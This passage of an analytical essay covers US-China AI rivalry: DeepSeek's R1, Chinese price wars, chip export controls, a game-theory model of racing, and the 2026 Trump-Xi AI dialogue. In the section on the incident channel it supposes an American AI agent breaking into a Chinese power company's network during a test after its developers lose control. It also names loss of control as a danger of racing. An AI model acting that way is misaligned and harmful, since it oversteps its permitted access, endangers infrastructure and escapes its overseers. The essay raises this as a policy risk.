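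In Washington, people mostly used R1 to support what they already wanted. David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But according to Transformer, Trump had revoked the order on January 20, the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been the reason. Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson about government intervention, arguing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that democracies needed better models than China's and should therefore keep restricting chip exports to China. Trump called R1 a wake-up call, but it did not produce a lasting policy on chips. His administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April and allowed them again in July. R1 probably did help the case for open models, which the AI Action Plan endorsed that summer.

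American companies did not cut their spending after DeepSeek released R1. Four days after the release, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and the company later raised that figure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also kept building data centers. American labs kept their strongest models closed, and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, was weaker than the best models the company sold.

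The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek led OpenAI to declare an emergency, promise faster releases and reconsider its opposition to open models. American AI companies therefore respond to Chinese rivals as well as to one another. The clearest effects were on the price of American models and who could use them. There is less evidence that R1 changed how fast anyone tried to reach AGI, partly because the American labs were already moving so fast.

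### Pressure from cheap models

Chinese models continued to put pressure on American companies in the market for models that customers can run or modify themselves. Sebastian Raschka estimated that in December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. An American company that wants to lead in open models therefore has to catch up with Chinese rivals.

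Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives two examples of Americans responding to Chinese competition. Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open-source AI so that it could compete with Chinese models, and Nvidia released an open model, Nemotron 3.5. Chatham House presents Nvidia's release as a break with the American pattern of closed models. This slightly overstates the change, since Meta had been publishing model weights for years. Even without Chinese competition, Nvidia would have a reason to publish models, because companies that run them need chips.

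This pressure matters most to companies that publish models or sell cheap ones. It matters less to Anthropic, whose best models compete mainly with those of OpenAI and Google. Even Anthropic might have to respond if Chinese labs offered a model nearly as good as its best at a much lower price, but Moonshot's discount in October 2026 was much smaller than DeepSeek's in 2025.

### Rivalry inside China

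Chinese AI companies also compete with one another on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens of input. About a week later ByteDance offered a model for even less. On May 21 Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and within hours Baidu made two of its own free. Tencent made a small model free the next day. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that summer that the company had set its price a little above its costs and had not expected the others to be so sensitive about price.

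These cuts are hard to explain as a response to American prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their services in mainland China. The Chinese companies were competing with one another for local developers, who could switch between them. The firms that had learned to run models cheaply during this price war later began to win American users. Rivalry between Chinese companies thus put pressure on OpenAI, even if none of them had cut prices to compete with it.

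Release dates follow a similar pattern. Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of its staff would normally be with their families. Reuters took the timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. Alibaba claimed that the model beat DeepSeek's V3, but also compared it with models from OpenAI and Meta, so it was watching rivals in both countries.

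DeepSeek seems to have changed Baidu's plans most. Baidu's Robin Li had argued in 2024 that closed models were better than open ones. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next main model, which it did in June. A year later, ByteDance was advertising its Doubao chatbot at Beijing's main airport, as a photograph published by Brookings shows. Much of this is ordinary competition for customers.

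Chinese labs compete with one another on price and popularity, but look to the leading American labs when deciding what to build next. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and Yao Shunyu expected OpenAI to lead the next big change in method. American labs have had less reason to look to China for technical direction, though they copy useful Chinese techniques.

### Motives that outsiders cannot see

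Companies name different rivals to different audiences. In Washington they talk about China, because officials can act on that threat. They talk more about Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to staff and customers, who might leave for those companies. Altman's code red memo, which was meant to make employees work harder on ChatGPT, warned them about Google's growing popularity. What executives say to either audience doesn't reliably show what worries them most.

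Even private emails are incomplete evidence of why companies act. Musk may not have known how much China influenced his decision when he called it "another reason" in 2017. Courts and companies also release only some documents, usually the ones that matter to a dispute. A lawsuit about OpenAI's nonprofit status will produce many emails about control and money but few about whether a Chinese model changed the date of a training run.

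Internal schedules would be better evidence. If a lab moved a training run from June to April the day after a Chinese release, the reason would be fairly clear. But the public almost never sees such schedules. GPT-5.2 is a partial exception, because we know its testers had the model before Altman's code red memo. Without that detail, its release ten days after the memo would have looked like a direct response to Google.

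## Are the two governments creating a race by reacting to each other?

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state takes a step for its own safety, the step makes another state feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind. For example, American officials might restrict chip sales purely as a precaution, while Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country back. Such reactions are easier to trace between governments than between companies, because governments publish their export rules with dates and usually give reasons for them.

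### How distrust can start a race

The following game is an illustration with invented scores. The United States and China each decide whether to race to AGI or to hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Holding back means continuing to develop AI, but at a pace that leaves more time for safety.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
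| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but holding back alone is the worst result. The right choice therefore depends on trust. Suppose Washington thinks the probability that Beijing will hold back is *p*. Its average scores are:

- holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Holding back scores 4*p* on average and racing scores *p* + 2, where *p* is Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing will hold back. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. At 80 percent, holding back scores 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 60 percent, holding back scores 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Washington should race even though it still thinks Beijing will probably hold back. The same calculation applies to Beijing. If it sees Washington preparing to race, it becomes less confident that Washington will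 hold back, and both countries can end up racing for 2 points each when both would have preferred to hold back for 4.

If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible value of *p*. A government then does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so promises and inspections that reduce distrust no longer help. The scores are now in the same order as in the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing.

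The two extra points stand for a decisive strategic advantage, and only one government needs to believe in that advantage for both to race. If Washington thinks the prize is worth 5 points, it will race whatever Beijing does. Even if Beijing thinks the prize is worth only 3, it then gets 2 points for racing and none for holding back, so it races too. China's apparent lack of interest in reaching AGI first would therefore not prevent a race if American leaders were convinced that getting there first would bring a decisive advantage.

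Real governments have more choices than this, and they can watch each other and change their minds. So the question is whether each government has actually moved closer to racing because of what the other did.

### Chip controls and their answers

Jake Sullivan described the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Xi Jinping saw a much broader effort, and in March 2023 he accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Both men may have been sincere, and a security dilemma can arise even when both sides are.

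Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, reacting more to Nvidia, which had designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, than to anything Beijing had done. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added limits on high-speed memory and put about 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in electronics and weapons. China's commerce ministry was clearly responding, although it must have prepared the ban beforehand, because it had required licences to export gallium and germanium since 2023.

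The two governments went through a fuller cycle of action and reaction in autumn 2025. On September 29 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On October 9 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but after he met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, both sides suspended their new measures for a year. So the two governments can provoke each other within days, but they can also suspend one restriction in return for another. The dispute was over supplies and trade, and neither government is known to have sped up an AGI programme as a result.

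It is harder to say how far American controls caused China's effort to make its own chips. They cannot have started it, because Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency the following year. The fund raised money in 2014, 2019 and 2024, so a third round was probably due whatever Washington did. But the third round raised 344 billion yuan, compared with about 204 billion in the second. The controls also gave Chinese technology companies, which had preferred Nvidia, a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The Chinese government wants Washington to believe this, but it also fits what has happened since 2022.

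### Researchers who stay at home

Beijing has also become more protective of its AI experts. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away confidential information, or that the Americans would detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The precedent they had in mind was Canada's arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at Washington's request in 2018.

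The fear of detention is a reaction to American behaviour from more than six years earlier. DeepSeek's sudden success a month before the advice probably better explains its timing, because it gave China more secrets to protect. The limits are also informal, and outsiders know about them only from press reports. They are a weak sign of a race, although China probably wouldn't try to keep its researchers at home if it considered them replaceable.

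### When Washington offered chips

Washington eased its pressure on China twice in 2025 and Beijing did not relax, which suggests that Beijing is not only reacting to American pressure. In July the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

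In December Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200, and Beijing limited those imports too. Nearly a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chips, and thought the country was probably many years behind.

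A security dilemma can explain this as well as ordinary industrial policy can, since Lutnick had said openly that the chip sales were meant to make China dependent. The American decision to sell more chips did not reassure Beijing, and it probably could not have without some guarantee that the sales would continue.

### New controls in autumn 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of some models overseas but would not stop foreigners from using them through a website or app. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely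 exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The proposal came a few weeks after the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but Beijing was probably already preparing it before the accusation. The press had reported in the summer that Beijing was considering such limits, and China had restricted exports of some algorithms in 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The proposal may have more to do with the growing value of Chinese models than with retaliation, since a country has little reason to control exports of technology that nobody abroad wants.

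The US government had also told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services. On October 20, four days after proposing its own controls, China's commerce ministry expressed "resolute opposition" to the American ones (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Washington's next step mattered more for compute. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, which the older controls on physical shipments did not prevent. On November 16 the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this. According to the law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), data centers now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments of these chips to Indonesia,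 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

American politics and an old loophole seem to explain the rule better than any recent Chinese move. The American government did not present it as an answer to China's draft controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said that they were bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who had expected some parts of the rule but not others, noted that Congress was closely scrutinizing the administration over chips reaching China. A scandal at Nvidia had also just led its chief executive,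 Jensen Huang, to resign.

Chinese officials still treated the rule as a hostile act. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that it went against the two sides' common understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way". A government can therefore provoke the other's next move without having reacted to anything itself. Beijing sees only the restriction and cannot easily tell whether it came from a plan to hold China back, a legal loophole or a scandal in Washington.

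### What Trump and Xi agreed

In the same months, the two governments were setting up their first regular talks on AI. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI.

| Meeting | What they agreed about AI | American account | Chinese account | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold talks between the two governments | Emphasis on practical deals | "Two leading AI powers" need to work together | The aim of the talks |
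| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet in November | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI should not act alone in "major military actions" | Xi's opening remarks stressed managing differences in general | What "major" and "involved" mean |

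The Chinese account of the first meeting comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also said in May that they wanted "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their statements and concludes that they meant different things by it. Liu writes that Washington promoted deals afterwards, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

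The suspicion remained that summer. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. Talks will do little to build trust if one side takes the invitation as a sign of weakness.

The officials did meet, shortly before Xi's state visit in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they met during the regular trade negotiations. The two leaders then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

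The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese State Council used "AI" throughout its own account (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but it could cause confusion. A channel for "super intelligence incidents" sounds like it is for a machine escaping human control, while one for "AI incidents" could also cover a faulty chatbot.

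The more serious gap is that nobody has said publicly when either side should use the channel. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Washington would have good reason to call quickly to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the call would also reveal what the agent can do and that its developers had lost control of it. Without an agreed rule, officials would have to weigh that trade-off during the crisis.

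On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, another department published the remote-access rule, which his department had helped write.

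Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and friendly opening remarks, but no solution to the dispute over chips. Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, which offers little assurance because the contest could last longer than either man's time in office.

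Bessent announced the agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. It goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a commander could approve an operation and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets for hours, and each government could still claim that a human had been involved. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

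None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In the game's terms, they don't change the scores but may raise trust a little. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think this is the right ambition. They want a modest exchange on shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, that excludes export controls. They also want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials, because talks in Geneva stalled in 2024. Their advice is sensible, but it asks Beijing to leave out the subject it cares about most. The Chinese delegates soon turned to export controls in the 2024 talks, and the 2026 dialogue began inside trade negotiations, where the subject is hard to avoid.

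### Could American racing change China's mind?

Rendall and colleagues think that so far only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, but that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea takes hold. Part of their evidence that no such race exists is that neither country has introduced the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's limits on travel and AI exports in autumn 2026 weaken this point slightly because they are steps toward such controls. But DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to publish their best models, whereas nuclear laboratories would have kept comparable work secret.

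They see three dangers in racing. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is war. A race would make it harder to judge who is stronger, because AI systems cannot be counted like missiles, and would give a country that feared falling behind a reason to strike early. They doubt that either power would attack over data centers today, partly because leaders still tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. The third danger is that both countries would lose control of their AI.

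The third danger, losing control, makes racing worse for the winner too. If it lowers each score for racing by one point, racing alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth 1. Holding back is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will hold back too. Two governments that both feared losing control would therefore need much less trust to avoid a race.

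But leaders may accept the danger if they fear their rival more. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials could tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid lagging behind. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged America to win the AI competition, and Wang had bought the newspaper ad about the AI war, so the warning does not come only from people who oppose competing with China.

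The Soviet atomic bomb shows how a rival's success can change a government's priorities. Moscow had only a small programme during the Second World War, although its spies were reporting on the American one. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to build a bomb as fast as possible. Something similar could happen if an American lab visibly achieved superintelligence or the US government launched a Manhattan Project for it. But Stalin was responding to a weapon that had destroyed a city, which is much more frightening than a slogan about winning the AI race. After several years of such slogans, Beijing's plans are still mainly about adopting AI.

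Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the argument more generally. They accept that racing might be justified if the other side were certain to race, but point out that a country can influence its rival's actions. A government that treats Chinese intentions as fixed when choosing its policy leaves out one of that policy's main effects.

### Chinese critics of the race framing

Some Chinese scholars and former officials have made similar arguments. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, rejects the race framing. A text from the center warns that when major powers distrust each other, one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate escalation. It also warns that small groups could use AI to develop biological weapons that once required a state laboratory, which would benefit neither government. Fu Ying, a former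 vice foreign minister who founded the center, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were making it harder to manage AI's risks together.

These critics also have an interest in the matter. China is behind in compute and would gain if Washington relaxed. The Chinese government also officially favours cooperation, so scholars at a leading state university run no risk by calling for it. Their point about misread incidents is still sound, because it applies equally if a Chinese AI agent accidentally breaks into an American network. In public, Xi has also taken AI's dangers more seriously than Trump has, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports.

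### The case against restraint

The opposing case is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. Xi could decide tomorrow that China must reach AGI first, and outsiders might not find out for months. The United States could not make up lost time as quickly, because data centers take a year or more to build. On this view, it would be reckless for the United States to give up its lead just because China does not seem to want it now. China's leading labs already want to build AGI, and the state could take over their work.

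People who take this view also tend to think that falling behind would be far worse than the 0 it scores in the game. If holding back alone scores −10 instead of 0, Washington should hold back only if it is more than 92 percent sure that Beijing will too. Nobody can be that sure about a government that keeps its deliberations secret, and an incident hotline would not help much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner adds a safety argument. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make sure its AI was under control. A country with a rival close behind could not risk slowing down.

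Rendall and colleagues object that his plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without suffering unbearable losses. And the American government would have to want to give up some of its lead to allow more time for safety. The last condition looks doubtful at present, since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

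The worry about changing intentions is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't follow that even slight restraint would give up the lead. If American labs slowed down for six months, Chinese models might catch up, but the United States would still have far more compute and the labs could speed up again. The extra compute would lose most of its value only if self-improving AI could turn a few months into a permanent advantage. Supporters and opponents of restraint therefore disagree more about how suddenly AI will improve than about China.

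Some steps would make a race less dangerous without requiring either side to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of such a weapon, and they think the same is true of superintelligence, so they want governments to share solutions to AI safety problems even without an agreement. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a small start. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful to an army, whereas permissive action links do not make warheads more powerful.
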